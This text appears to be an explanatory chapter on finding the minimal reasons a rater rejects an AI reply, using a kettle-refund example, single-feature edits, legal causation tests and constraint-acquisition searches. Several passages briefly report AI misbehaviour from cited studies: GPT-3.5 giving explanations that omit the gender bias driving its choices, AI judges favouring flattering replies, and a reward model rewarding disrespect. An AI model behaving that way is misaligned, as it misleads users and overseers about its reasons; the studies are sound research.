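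The largest search of this kind with people used pictures. Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016), in *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision*, studied how much of an image people need to recognise an object. They started with ten greyscale images and reduced them step by step. Each patch had five possible reductions, four of them slightly smaller and one less sharp. If at least half of the viewers recognised a patch, the researchers tested its reductions on other people. A patch was minimal if it met this threshold but none of its five reductions did. Going from a minimal patch to its least recognisable reduction lowered the share of viewers who recognised the object by 57 percentage points on average.

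Ullman and colleagues avoided shifting standards by showing each person only one patch from each image, so nobody could recognise a blurred fragment just because they had already seen the whole object. This took about 14,000 people for 3,553 patches, or about 40 judgements per patch if everyone viewed all ten images. At that rate, the eight questions about the kettle reply would need more than 300 judgements, each from a person who had never seen the reply. A company could afford this for a standard reply sent to thousands of customers. The result would be a reason that holds for customers as a group, which might differ from the reason of the person who first complained.

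## Preparing altered versions of an output for the rater

A search for a minimal reason set works only if the versions differ only in the intended features. This is easy with a timetable, where blanking Monday's nine o'clock entry leaves Tuesday as it was, and people read the blank as "not decided yet". It is harder to change one feature of prose without changing another. If a developer shortens the kettle reply, it will probably lose some facts, and if the developer removes the apology, the rest may sound cold. The rater then judges a reply that has changed in two ways, and the developer can't tell from the verdict which change mattered.

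Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, ran into this problem when they wanted replies that differed in assertiveness. When they told language models to answer cautiously and with uncertainty, refusals rose from 3.5% to 24%, and the replies tended to be shorter and contain fewer factual claims. The models wrote new answers instead of editing existing ones, which left more room for side effects. But edits can be large too. Ross, Marasović and Peters (2021), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)*, describe a program that looks for the smallest edit that will change a classifier's decision. Its edits still changed between 17% and 33% of the words on average, depending on the dataset.

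### Deleting, replacing and imagining

To find out whether the wrong refund deadline matters, the developer could delete the sentence about the deadline, replace "14 days" with "30 days", or ask the rater to imagine that the deadline was right.

Deleting the deadline tests how the rater reacts to a reply without one. The rater might reject that reply because the customer no longer knows how long they have, a fault the original didn't have. Replacing a feature avoids this problem, but the result depends on what replaces it. A rater who accepts a brief apology in place of an effusive one might still reject a reply with no apology.

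Researchers who edit texts often distinguish between changing a detail and removing it. For *CEBaB* (2022), a collection of edited restaurant reviews, workers might, for example, change a review's opinion of the service from positive to negative, or from positive to unknown. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) had a language model either change a fact in a question or edit the question so that nobody could tell what the fact was.

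Asking the rater to imagine the change takes little effort and can't damage the text, but it only measures what raters predict they would do. Those predictions can be wrong, as the students' predictions about the messy crib were in Nisbett and Wilson's *Rabbit, Run* experiment.

A developer who collects both imagined and actual verdicts can check how well raters know their own reasons. Matton and colleagues made a similar comparison for AI models. They asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse, and over 100 trials it chose the woman 74% of the time. Its explanations mentioned age, skills and personality, but never gender. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, the model still chose the woman 70% of the time. They scored a model's explanations by correlating how much changing each fact shifted the model's answers with how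 often the explanations implied that the fact mattered. A developer could calculate the same score for a rater, but would need many different replies, because a person who sees one question 100 times will remember it.

### Asking a language model to change one feature

Writing every version by hand is slow, so researchers usually use a language model. The instructions can be very simple. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "Rewrite this response to express negative sentiment and change nothing else." Models are good at making the requested change but less reliable at keeping everything else the same.

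*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh et al., 2025) used such edits to train reward models that pay less attention to superficial features like length. The researchers first had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash name five attributes that should determine an answer's quality, such as factuality and relevance, which are the "causal rubrics" of the title. Gemini then improved one attribute at a time in answers that had lost a comparison, and worsened one at a time in answers that had won. The researchers paired each edited answer with its original for training, knowing in advance which of the two should win.

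They checked the pairs automatically, for example by scoring their fluency, and kept only those on which an ordinary reward model was unsure or disagreed with the intended winner. This filter finds examples that a new reward model can learn from, but it is a poor test of the edits. If an intended improvement made an answer worse, the ordinary reward model would rightly disagree with the label, and the filter would keep the pair. Training on the filtered pairs still raised one model's accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, from 81.2% to 87.8%. Training on many thousands of pairs can tolerate some bad edits, but one bad edit can ruin the explanation of a single rejection.

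Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that superficial features often change along with the target feature, as when a clearer answer is also longer. To correct for this, they paired the same two answers with an unrelated question and trained the reward model to score them as a tie. This method has no obvious counterpart for human raters, who would reject both answers as irrelevant.

In *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2025) edited replies to find out why a reward model preferred one to another. For each of 15 attributes, including correctness, clarity and verbosity, they prompted GPT-4o to pick out the words relevant to it, then edit the reply around those words to make the winner worse or the loser better in that respect. In one example, a student asks how to pass a chemistry exam, and the winning reply recommends revising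 bonding types and practising with a friend. Changing "bonding types" to "some things" makes the reply less helpful, but it still wins, whereas changing "practise with a friend" to "copy from a friend" makes it lose.

In two datasets of short replies, Jiang and colleagues found edits to both the preferred reply and the rejected one that reversed the preference in 69% and 80% of comparisons. In a dataset of longer replies, they found such edits for only 33%. The edits also revealed strange preferences. One reward model correctly favoured a reply that avoided helping someone bet on dog fights, but scored it higher still when it was edited to be disrespectful to the user.

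The researchers checked the edits by measuring how much each one differed from the original in wording and in meaning. Their edits stayed closer to the original meaning than those of two simpler methods, but the average distance in wording was above 0.6 for the short replies, which suggests that the changes amounted to more than half of the words. The researchers also couldn't tell from these measures whether an edit changed only the intended attribute. A version of the kettle reply that corrected the deadline but also dropped a "please" would score almost as well as one that only corrected the deadline.

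*LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test. A model labelled every listed feature before and after each edit. The edit passed only if the target had changed as intended and no more than one or two other features had changed. If it failed, the model tried again, up to five times, with feedback on what had gone wrong. For the kettle reply, even one extra change would be too many, because it could be the change that affects the rater's verdict. The same model wrote and checked the edits. That suited the researchers, who were studying how the model itself perceives text, but a developer who wants to know what a person will notice should use a different checker.

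### Side effects of rewriting

Language models tend to tidy up whatever they rewrite. Reber and colleagues demonstrated this by adding typos to film reviews that began with a vowel. A review's first letter should not affect a reward model's score. But when GPT-4o rewrote one of these reviews to begin with a consonant, it also corrected the typos, and the score rose from −7.6 to −5.6. Anyone comparing the two versions might have concluded that the reward model penalized reviews for beginning with a vowel.

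To solve this, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the review a second time, so that it began with a vowel again. The score stayed at −5.6. Both rewrites had lost their typos, so comparing them gave the right answer. Across all the reviews, this comparison showed almost no effect of the first letter, however many typos the researchers had added. The extra step is cheap, since rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

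The method assumes that rewriting has the same side effects in both directions, and that those side effects don't interact with the target feature. Correcting typos fits the first assumption. Changing the length may not, because a model could drop facts when shortening a reply and invent facts when lengthening one. The method also estimates an average over many texts, so random side effects cancel out in a way they don't in one rater's verdict on one reply.

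People often like rewritten text too. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), raters tended to prefer scientific texts improved by a language model, especially for clarity and excitement, although individual raters differed. In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), a study of grammar correction, people preferred a rewritten sentence to a more lightly corrected one in 83% of the pairs on which they agreed, but the percentages suggest there were only 12 such pairs. The rewrites in these studies were meant to improve the text, so a neutral paraphrase may have a smaller effect. Still, a rater who accepts an edited kettle reply may just be responding to smoother sentences.

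### Edited replies in front of people

Researchers developed most of these editing methods to train reward models or probe AI systems, and only a few studies have shown such edits to people. Of these, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) is the closest to what a developer would need. It used the double-rewrite method to create pairs of replies meant to differ in only one of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattering agreement or vagueness. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. They chose the better reply or a tie, and in most cases also wrote a short justification.

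People and models reacted differently to some of the edits. AI models acting as judges preferred the flattering version in about 75% to 85% of pairs, while people preferred it in about 50%. For list formatting, people agreed with the reward models, which chose the version with a list about 90% of the time. But in an ordinary training dataset, when only one of two replies had a list, people chose it 65.5% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that a feature may be more noticeable when little else differs. If so, a single-feature edit can show that a feature matters to a rater who would have overlooked it in normal use.

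Some of the edits also changed more than one feature. In the paper's example of added length, the original says in one short sentence that exercise is good for the heart, muscles and stress. The longer version recommends jogging or cycling for at least 30 minutes a day and mentions cortisol levels. A rater might prefer it for the practical advice or reject it for the technical language.

*CEBaB* checked its altered texts more carefully. After workers had edited the reviews, other workers labelled what each version said about the food, service, noise and ambiance, and five more gave it an overall star rating. According to *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022), the editing turned 2,299 original reviews into 15,089 texts. But the raters judged how much the reviewer had liked the restaurant, not whether the text was acceptable. Neither study looked for the smallest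 set of features behind one person's rejection.

### A procedure for single-feature edits

The following procedure combines the most useful parts of these methods.

1. **List the features** and write a replacement for each before the rater sees any altered version. Note what else each replacement might disturb, such as the length or the tone.
2. **Edit as little text as possible.** For a local feature like the deadline, ask the model for the replacement passage alone and paste it into the reply. Software can then confirm that every other word is the same. Length and tone usually require a complete rewrite.
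3. **Have a second person or another model check the edit** without knowing its target. The checker marks all eight features in both versions and lists any other differences. In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026), two experts checked whether each edit had introduced the intended feature and whether the better of two replies was still better. The second question detects serious damage, but it could miss a small loss of courtesy that a particular rater minds.
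4. **Include an unchanged paraphrase**, which rewords the reply but keeps all eight features. If the rater accepts it, rewording alone was enough to reverse the verdict, and the developer can't credit an accepted rewrite to its target feature.
5. **Randomise the order** as far as possible. A search has to choose each version in response to earlier answers, but the developer can still insert the controls at random points.
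6. **Hide which version is the original.** Use neutral labels and don't highlight the changes, since a rater may be more lenient towards a reply labelled "corrected". Raters may recognise a reply that they have already rejected, so it helps to use the paraphrase in its place for later comparisons.

### Removing the toaster

Even a simple deletion can fail to isolate the rater's reason, because it also shortens the reply. Suppose the developer has corrected the deadline in the kettle reply, and the rater still rejects it. The reply is now 160 words long, and the toaster offer takes up 40 of them. The developer deletes the offer, and the rater accepts the remaining 120 words.

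Removing the offer also made the reply a quarter shorter, so the developer can't conclude that the rater disliked the offer. A rater who rejects anything over 140 words would have given the same two verdicts. Replacing the offer with a short closing line doesn't solve this, because the reply would still be under 140 words.

The control that separates the two explanations is a version in which 40 words of neutral text, such as the shop's address and opening hours, replace the offer. If the rater accepts this version, removing the offer was enough without making the reply shorter. A second control keeps the offer and cuts 40 words elsewhere without losing any content. Together, the controls distinguish four kinds of rater:

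| Version | Words | Rater objects to the offer | Rater objects to the length | Rater objects to either | Rater objects only to both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer kept | 160 | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
| Offer deleted | 120 | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| Offer replaced with neutral text of equal length | 160 | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected | Accepted |
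| Offer kept, other text shortened | 120 | Rejected | Accepted | Rejected | Accepted |

The first of the four rater columns shows the kettle rater's verdicts. All the raters give the same verdicts on the first two versions, so without the controls the developer would have learned nothing about which explanation was right.

In the second control, the cuts should come from the return instructions, even though the effusive apology is easier to cut. The kettle rater accepts a sales offer if the apology is brief, so cutting the apology would make the rater accept the reply, and the developer would wrongly conclude that length caused the rejection. The checker should confirm that the apology is still effusive.

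Adding two controls to every edit would triple the number of altered versions the rater must read. It is more practical to run the search first and add controls only for the features it returns. Here, all four versions contain an effusive apology, so the developer needs a fifth version, with the offer and a brief apology, to find out whether the offer alone is enough to make the rater reject the output.

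## Rejections with several overlapping reasons

The rater would still reject the kettle reply if its refund deadline were corrected, because the rater also objects to the combination of an effusive apology and a sales offer. The rejection is overdetermined, meaning it has more than one minimal reason set. A developer who fixes only one set will get another rejection, and one who removes each feature separately may conclude that none of them matters. Courts face the same difficulty when a harm has several causes, and legal scholars have proposed a test that also works for rejected replies.

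### Four patterns

| Pattern | Example | Question that identifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Independent reasons | A rater rejects any wrong deadline and any sales offer | Would you reject a reply with only this fault? |
| Faults that matter only together | The kettle rater rejects an effusive apology with a sales offer, but accepts either alone | Would you accept the reply if it had only one of the two? |
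| Small faults that add up | A rater tolerates any two small faults, such as bullet points and an informal tone, but not three | If a different small fault replaced one of these, would you still reject the reply? |
| One glaring fault | A rater sees the wrong deadline in the first line and stops reading | What did the rest of the reply say? |

The developer can show the rater an actual version instead of asking them to imagine it, except in the case of the glaring fault. The replacement question helps distinguish faults that matter only together from faults that add up. In both cases, the rater accepts each fault alone but rejects them together. If an informal tone replaces the sales offer, the kettle rater accepts the reply, but a rater who merely counts faults still rejects it.

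A developer can't tell from altered versions alone whether a rater rejected the original for one glaring fault or for several independent reasons. A rater who stopped reading at the deadline might also reject a version with only the apology and the sales offer, once they had read that far. The developer therefore has to ask what the rater noticed the first time, soon after the verdict, for example whether the reply advertised anything. A rater who doesn't know probably never reached the offer, though they may have forgotten it.

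Courts deal with similar patterns. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, Anglo-American courts commonly hold people liable when their acts did harm only in combination, when each act would have been enough alone, or when any two out of three would have been enough. But someone whose fire reaches a house after another fire has already burned it down is not liable for the loss.

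### Why removing one fault at a time fails

If a developer asks "would you have accepted the reply without this?", the kettle rater truthfully says no about the deadline. The rater also says no about each of the other seven features, because the wrong deadline would remain. The sales offer therefore gets the same answer as the bullet points, which don't matter. The question works once only one reason is left. After the developer corrects the deadline, the rater answers yes for the apology and for the sales offer, and no for everything else.

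Raters' answers are also misleading when faults add up. Suppose a rater tolerates two small faults but not three. If a reply has four, removing any one still leaves too many, so each fault seems harmless, but if it has exactly three, removing any one makes the reply acceptable, so each seems decisive.

Lawyers call this question the "but for" test: would the victim have suffered the harm but for the defendant's act? Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, notes that many legal texts still endorse the test, although scholars have long recognised that it is inadequate. In the standard counterexample, two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. The test implies that neither fire was a cause, because the other would have burned the house down anyway. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, courts uniformly reject this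 conclusion.

One attempt to save the test is to describe the harm more precisely and ask whether the house would have burned at the same time and in the same way. The equivalent for a rater is to score the reply instead of only accepting or rejecting it. Correcting the deadline might raise the kettle reply's score from 1 to 2 out of 5, which would show that the deadline mattered even though the rater still rejects the reply. An objection in the encyclopedia is that a sufficiently precise description makes everything a cause of everything else. Similarly, any small edit might change a rater's score.

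The American Law Institute, which publishes influential summaries of American law, suggested asking whether an act was a "substantial factor" in the harm. The encyclopedia calls this test circular and vague. Asking raters on a form whether the tone was a "major factor" has the same weakness, because they have to decide for themselves what counts as major.

### A necessary element of a sufficient set

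In 1985 the legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a test that handles the two fires. *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* describes how he built on earlier work by Hart and Honoré and by Mackie. Under the test, a factor is a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set. This means the factor belongs to a set of conditions that were actually present and were together enough for the result, but would not have been enough without it. Each fire passes because it was enough to burn the house on its own.

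For a rejected reply, a feature $f$ passes the test if the reply contains some set of features $S$ that the rater rejects as it stands but accepts without $f$:

$$p(S)=1 \quad\text{and}\quad p(S\setminus\{f\})=0$$

The wrong deadline passes with $S=\{A\}$, and the apology and the sales offer both pass with $S=\{E,F\}$. The bullet points fail, because removing them never changes the kettle rater's verdict.

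If rejection is monotone, the features that pass are exactly those that belong to at least one minimal reason set. Any member of a minimal reason set passes, because the set itself can serve as $S$. Conversely, if the rater rejects a set with $f$ and accepts it without $f$, removing features that aren't needed for rejection, one at a time, leaves a minimal reason set. This set contains $f$, because the rater accepts every smaller version of the original set without $f$.

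This suggests a better way to test the apology. The developer first corrects the deadline, then compares the corrected reply with and without the effusive apology, instead of just removing the apology from the original reply.

Wright's test needs more care when a possible cause comes too late. The fire that arrived after the house had burned down was not part of a sufficient set, because one necessary condition, a house to burn, was missing. A sales offer at the end of a reply can't have influenced a rater who stopped reading on reaching the deadline. Partly to deal with such cases, Beckers combines Wright's test with a weak requirement that a cause must make a difference. A developer who wants to explain the original verdict should list only the deadline. A developer who wants to repair the reply should also list the apology and the sales offer, because the rater may well see them next time.

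Weigand (2019) criticizes tests based on sets in *Tort Law—The Wrongful Demise of But For Causation*, warning that the "causal set" idea in recent American legal guidance could make people liable for conduct that was neither necessary nor sufficient for the harm. The apology in the original kettle reply was likewise neither necessary nor sufficient for the rejection. The objection is serious when somebody has to pay damages, but a developer risks little by listing the apology, provided the record shows that it mattered only in combination with the sales offer.

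### From reasons to repairs

After a first search finds {A}, the developer corrects the deadline and shows the rater the reply again. The rater still rejects it, so the developer repeats the halving search on the other seven features. Suppose the two parts are B to D and E to H.

| Question | Version shown | Verdict | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {B, C, D} | Accepted | The reason includes at least one of E, F, G and H |
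| 2 | {B, C, D, E, F} | Rejected | G and H stay off |
| 3 | {B, C, D, E} | Accepted | F is needed |
| 4 | {B, C, D, F} | Accepted | E is needed |
| 5 | {E, F} | Rejected | B, C and D stay off |

The search finds {E, F} after five more questions. Dividing the list after E instead would separate the apology from the sales offer and raise that number to eight.

The developer now knows two reasons and has to break both. Only a correct deadline breaks {A}, but either a plainer apology or a neutral closing line breaks {E, F}. If there are no other reasons, the minimal repair sets are {A, E} and {A, F}. The shop can then choose whether to keep the original apology or the advertisement.

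Two more questions confirm that there are no other minimal reason sets. The developer shows the reply first with A and E switched off, then with A and F switched off, and the rater accepts both versions. Any other minimal reason set would have to leave out A and either E or F, since no minimal reason set can contain another. The whole set would therefore be present in one of these two versions, and the rater would have rejected that version.

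The general rule for a monotone rater is that switching off a set of features $R$ makes the reply acceptable exactly when

$$R\cap X\neq\emptyset \quad\text{for every minimal reason set } X$$

The rater rejects the repaired reply if it still contains a complete reason set, and accepts it otherwise. A repair $R$ therefore works exactly when it removes something from every reason set. Mathematicians call such an $R$ a hitting set. Ignatiev and colleagues base their proof of the link between reasons and repairs on Reiter's work from the 1980s on diagnosing faults.

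The rule also works in reverse. If a developer knows that {A, E} and {A, F} are the only minimal repairs, the minimal reasons are the minimal sets that share a feature with each repair, which are {A} and {E, F}. It follows that a feature belongs to some minimal reason exactly when it belongs to some minimal repair, as *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states. If an editor's correction really is minimal, it is therefore evidence about the reasons for rejection, even if the editor never explains it.

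Some rejections with several overlapping reasons can still be repaired by changing a single feature. *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey, 2026) studies simple programs that accept or reject strings of letters. One program rejects "accc" for two reasons, one involving the first and second letters and the other the first and fourth. Changing the first letter to "b" removes both reasons. Finding the smallest repair can be very slow when there are many reasons, because the problem is NP-hard, but *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that modern solvers can handle it in practice. For one reply with a few reasons, a developer can find the smallest repair by hand.

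### Searching for every reason

The halving search comes from QuAcq, a constraint acquisition system that finds one reason for each rejected example before moving on to a new one. *Multiple Constraint Acquisition* (Arcangioli, Bessiere and Lazaar, 2016) extended QuAcq to find all the minimal reason sets of one rejected example. The extended system, MultiAcq, removes one item at a time for as long as the user rejects what is left. Once the user accepts every version with one item fewer, the remaining items form a minimal reason set. MultiAcq then goes back and tries all the other removals, skipping any version that contains a known reason or that earlier acceptances have already cleared.

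Going back can take many questions. If MultiAcq started by removing H from the kettle reply and had to consider every combination, it would need 103 questions. Seven of these would find {A}, one would be about {E, F}, and the other 95 would be about versions the rater accepts.

*Efficient Multiple Constraint Acquisition* (Tsouros and Stergiou, 2021) introduced MQuAcq, which uses halving to find each reason. After finding one, it creates a new version for each feature in that reason, with that feature switched off, and searches these versions in turn. This can't miss another minimal reason set, because every other such set lacks at least one feature of the reason already found. The search of the kettle reply above followed the same procedure and took 11 questions: three to find {A}, one to check the reply with the deadline corrected, five to find {E, F} and two to confirm that there was nothing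 else.

The published comparisons count the questions needed to learn all the rules of a puzzle or timetable, not to explain one rejection. "Zebra" is a logic puzzle with 25 unknowns. The columns marked "with skipping" are for versions of QuAcq and MQuAcq whose improved halving search avoids questions with predictable answers.

| Problem | Source | QuAcq | MultiAcq | MQuAcq | QuAcq with skipping | MQuAcq with skipping |
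|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | Arcangioli and colleagues | 10,110 | 3,821 | – | – | – |
| Zebra | Arcangioli and colleagues | 771 | 823 | – | – | – |
| Sudoku | Tsouros and Stergiou | 11,529 | 14,508 | 14,935 | 5,960 | 6,865 |
| Zebra | Tsouros and Stergiou | 775 | 975 | 783 | 496 | 469 |
| Exam timetable | Tsouros and Stergiou | 3,856 | 3,086 | 3,747 | 1,451 | 1,222 |

The two studies got opposite results on sudoku. MultiAcq needed 62% fewer questions than QuAcq in the first and 26% more in the second. Tsouros and Stergiou gave the systems twice as many possible rules to consider, which may explain much of the difference, since MultiAcq uses many of its questions to rule out possibilities.

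MQuAcq alone didn't reliably reduce the number of questions either. Skipping predictable questions made a much bigger difference. With skipping, MQuAcq still used more questions on sudoku than QuAcq did, but it learned 801 rules instead of 648. MQuAcq therefore used 8.6 questions per rule, compared with 9.2 for QuAcq.

The clearer benefit of looking for several reasons is that the system needs fewer complete examples. For sudoku, the number fell from 659 with QuAcq to 37 with MQuAcq. This would help a developer with only a few rejected replies learn more from each.

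### When there are too many reasons to list

Suppose a rater rejects the kettle reply whenever it has at least four of its eight features, whichever they are. Every group of four is then a minimal reason set, and the number of such groups is

$$\binom{8}{4}=\frac{8\times7\times6\times5}{4\times3\times2\times1}=70$$

To make the full reply acceptable, the developer can leave at most three of the eight features on, so any five features form a minimal repair set. There are 56 such sets. By a theorem of Emanuel Sperner, eight features can have at most 70 minimal reason sets, and 20 features can have at most 184,756.

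Even the best search would take too long with this rater. To be certain of the rule without guessing its form, the developer would need to see the rater reject all 70 versions with four features and accept all 56 versions with three. That is 126 verdicts for a rule that fits in one short sentence. A developer who suspects that faults are adding up should therefore test the count directly, by showing a few random versions with three faults and a few with four, instead of listing more sets. If some faults count for more than others, captured weights, which describe each feature's influence over many judgements, will summarise the rater better than any list of sets.

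The kettle rater's rule is much easier to confirm, because four verdicts are enough. The rater rejects {A} and {E, F}, and accepts the full reply when either A and E or A and F are removed. Each of the other 252 versions either contains one of the rejected versions or is part of one of the accepted ones, so the four verdicts determine the rest. A developer who guesses the reasons correctly can check them with four questions, while MQuAcq needs 11 to find them.

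The guess can come from the rater's own explanation, as in a search for a single reason. Bessiere, Carbonnel and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Queries for Constraint Acquisition*, note that some users may be able to list every rule that an example breaks. The kettle rater names both minimal reason sets in the comment "Wrong deadline. Also, don't grovel and then try to sell me a toaster".

### When to stop

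A complete search is seldom worth the rater's time. The table compares three stopping rules for the kettle reply, using the halving search.

| Rule | Questions | What the developer learns | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first reason | 4, including a check that the rater accepts the reply with all eight features off | {A} | Sending a complaint to the right team |
| Repair and repeat until the rater accepts | 10 | {A}, {E, F} and one working repair | Producing an acceptable reply |
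| Find every reason | 11 | Both reasons, both minimal repairs, and that there are no others | Standard replies to thousands of customers, or medical advice |

Finding every reason takes only one more question here because there are two reasons. For the rater who rejects any output with four faults, repairing a fault and repeating the search would end after five repairs, while a complete search would need to find all 70 reasons.

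Repairing and repeating sometimes changes more than necessary. Suppose another rater objects to a sales offer whenever the reply also has an effusive apology or an informal tone. The developer finds that the apology and the offer together caused the rejection, and tones down the apology. The rater rejects the reply again because of the offer and the informal tone, so the developer removes the offer, and the rater accepts. Removing the offer alone would have been enough. To catch this, the developer can restore each repaired feature in turn and see whether the rater still accepts the reply.

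Searching the list once in each direction is a quick way to look for a second reason. For the kettle reply, the A-to-H search returns {A} and the H-to-A search returns {E, F}, using eight questions in total. But getting the same answer twice doesn't prove there is only one reason. If a rater's minimal reason sets were {B} and {A, C}, both directions would return {B}.

Longer searches also give the rater more chances to make a mistake. If each answer independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, all 11 answers in the complete search are right only 57% of the time, compared with 86% for the three-question search. A developer should therefore confirm the results of a complete search with the four verdicts that settle the kettle rule, or their equivalent, before relying on them. If the questions run out first, the record should state that the list of reasons may be incomplete.

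### Recording more than one reason

| Record | Possible entry for the original kettle reply | Bias in the counts |
|---|---|---|
| Main reason | Wrong deadline | Undercounts reasons that usually accompany a more noticeable one |
| Ranking | Deadline, then sales offer, then apology | Makes the apology look like a minor fault, though it is harmless without the offer |
| Severity from 1 to 5 | Deadline 5, sales offer 4, apology 3 | Adding the scores treats each fault as a separate contribution |
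| All minimal reason sets | {A} and {E, F} | Gives extra weight to rejections that have many reasons |

The bias from recording only the main reason can be large. Suppose the kettle rater rejects 100 replies. Sixty have all eight features, 20 have the wrong deadline but no sales offer, and 20 have the apology and the sales offer but the right deadline. If the rater always names a wrong deadline as the main reason, the deadline will be recorded for 80 rejections. Correcting it would rescue only 20 replies, not the 80 the shop might expect. Removing the sales offer would also rescue only 20, and making both changes would rescue all 100.

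A ranking would show that the sales offer often comes second, but not that it would have led to rejection even if the deadline had been right. Severity scores don't show this either, and they are prone to halo effects. They work best when small faults add up to a rejection, because adding the scores then matches how the rater judges.

Recording all the minimal reason sets avoids these problems, but the developer still has to decide how to count them. If each set counts once, a rejection by the rater who objects to any four faults adds 70 reasons to the total, while one by the kettle rater adds two. Cuartas Granada and colleagues score each feature by the share of a decision's reason sets that contain it, which puts every decision on the same scale. For the original kettle reply, the deadline, the apology and the sales offer each score one half.

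They call this measure unbiased, and it doesn't favour any one explanation over the others, but it depends on how finely the developer divides the features. Suppose the sales offer consists of a picture of the toaster and a discount code, and the rater would object to either one when it appears with the apology. If the developer lists the picture and the code as separate features, there are three minimal reason sets instead of two. The deadline's share falls from one half to one third, and the apology's rises from one half to two thirds, although neither the reply nor the rater has changed.

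Counting how many rejected replies each possible repair would rescue is more useful for deciding what to fix. This count stays the same if the developer splits the sales offer into two features, as long as the repair removes both. To calculate it, the developer needs to know which reasons occurred together in each rejection. In the 100-reply example, {A} and {E, F} each occur 80 times, but those totals don't show that 60 of the replies had both.

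## Sorting reasons into categories and recording them

Before a developer can count how many raters share an objection, someone has to decide which comments mean the same thing. For example, "Wrong deadline", "it's 30 days, not 14" and "I'd have thought I was too late" could all be one complaint. Assigning each comment a reason code from a fixed list makes the comments countable. But a code leaves out detail, and on its own it doesn't show whether the rater gave that reason or someone else guessed it.

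### Building a list of codes

The first step is to read a sample of comments. A random sample is fine for finding common complaints, but comparing groups requires enough comments from each. For *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026) sampled 109 refused pull requests (proposed code changes that a project's maintainers can accept or refuse) from each of six groups, five AI coding agents and human programmers. This sample suits comparisons between agents, but its overall percentages don't describe refusals in general, because Claude Code had only 109 refusals in the dataset and OpenAI Codex had about 3,000.

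The next step is to draft categories or adapt an existing list. Nakashima and colleagues started with the categories from *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) and added four for refusals that didn't fit. One new category covered requests that people made only to try out an agent, a category that is hard to anticipate without reading the cases.

Each code then needs a rule that says what counts as evidence for it. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), for example, the code for duplicated work applies only if maintainers explicitly refer to the other request. Borderline cases make the rules clearer. A list for the shop's replies might look like this:

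| Code | Use it when the rater | Borderline case |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact | Says or implies that a statement is false | "14 days is stingy" criticises the policy, so use "other" |
| Missing content | Wants something the reply lacks | "Where's the form?" counts, although it is a question |
| Unwanted promotion | Objects to an offer or advertisement | "Pushy" counts only if the rater mentions the offer |
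| Tone | Objects to the manner of the reply | "Insincere" counts, but don't guess which sentence caused it |
| Form | Objects to the length or layout | "Too much to read" counts |
| Other | Gives a clear reason that no code covers | Copy the comment to a list for the next revision |
| Unclear | Gives a reason that the coder can't interpret | "Not for this customer" |
| No reason | Leaves the box empty or writes filler | "Bad" counts, because it only repeats the verdict |

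Two people then code the same comments independently, discuss their disagreements and revise the rules. They should measure agreement on new comments, because they have already settled the difficult cases in the first batch.

The percentage of matching answers makes rare codes look more reliable than they are. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the share of comments on which two coders agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

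$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Suppose two coders each apply "unwanted promotion" to 10% of comments, and they agree on 94% of all comments. They would agree on $0.1^2+0.9^2=82\%$ by chance, so kappa is only $0.12/0.18$, or about 0.67.

Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, followed a similar procedure for 353 rejected pull requests. After a pilot and a calibration stage, two annotators coded each request independently. Their kappa was about 0.90, but they had only three categories: a failure by the agent, a cause unrelated to the quality of its work, and "unknown", which they used for ambiguous cases. A finer list would probably produce less agreement. Two annotators can also interpret the evidence in the same way and both be wrong about why a maintainer rejected a request.

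### Breadth, overlap and "other"

A broad code such as "unhelpful" is easy to apply but too vague for an editor to know what to change. Narrow codes soon end up with few cases each. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) sorted 306 refusals into four themes and 14 sub-themes, and the sub-theme for incorrect fixes covered 5.6% of them, or about 17 cases. Two levels of codes are a reasonable compromise, because a developer can combine narrow codes later but would have to reread the comments to split a broad one.

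Lists of reasons can become very uneven when nobody maintains them. Many hospitals use software that warns doctors about dangerous drug combinations and lets them override the warning by choosing a reason. *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (2020) compared the lists at ten American sites. The shortest had three reasons and the longest had 100, and many sites offered reasons that had nothing to do with drug interactions. The researchers sorted the 177 different reasons they found into twelve categories.

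Some codes don't give a reason. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes an alert about high blood pressure that doctors could override with "will review chart" or "will discuss with patient". Both describe what the doctor will do next, but not what was wrong with the alert's advice. "Needs rewriting" would be equally uninformative as a code for rejecting an AI reply.

An "other" category is useful only if people explain why they chose it. According to *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, doctors chose "other" for 98 of 496 overrides but added an explanation to only 18 of those 98. If a form lists its codes in random order to keep hurried raters from favouring the first few, "other" should still come last.

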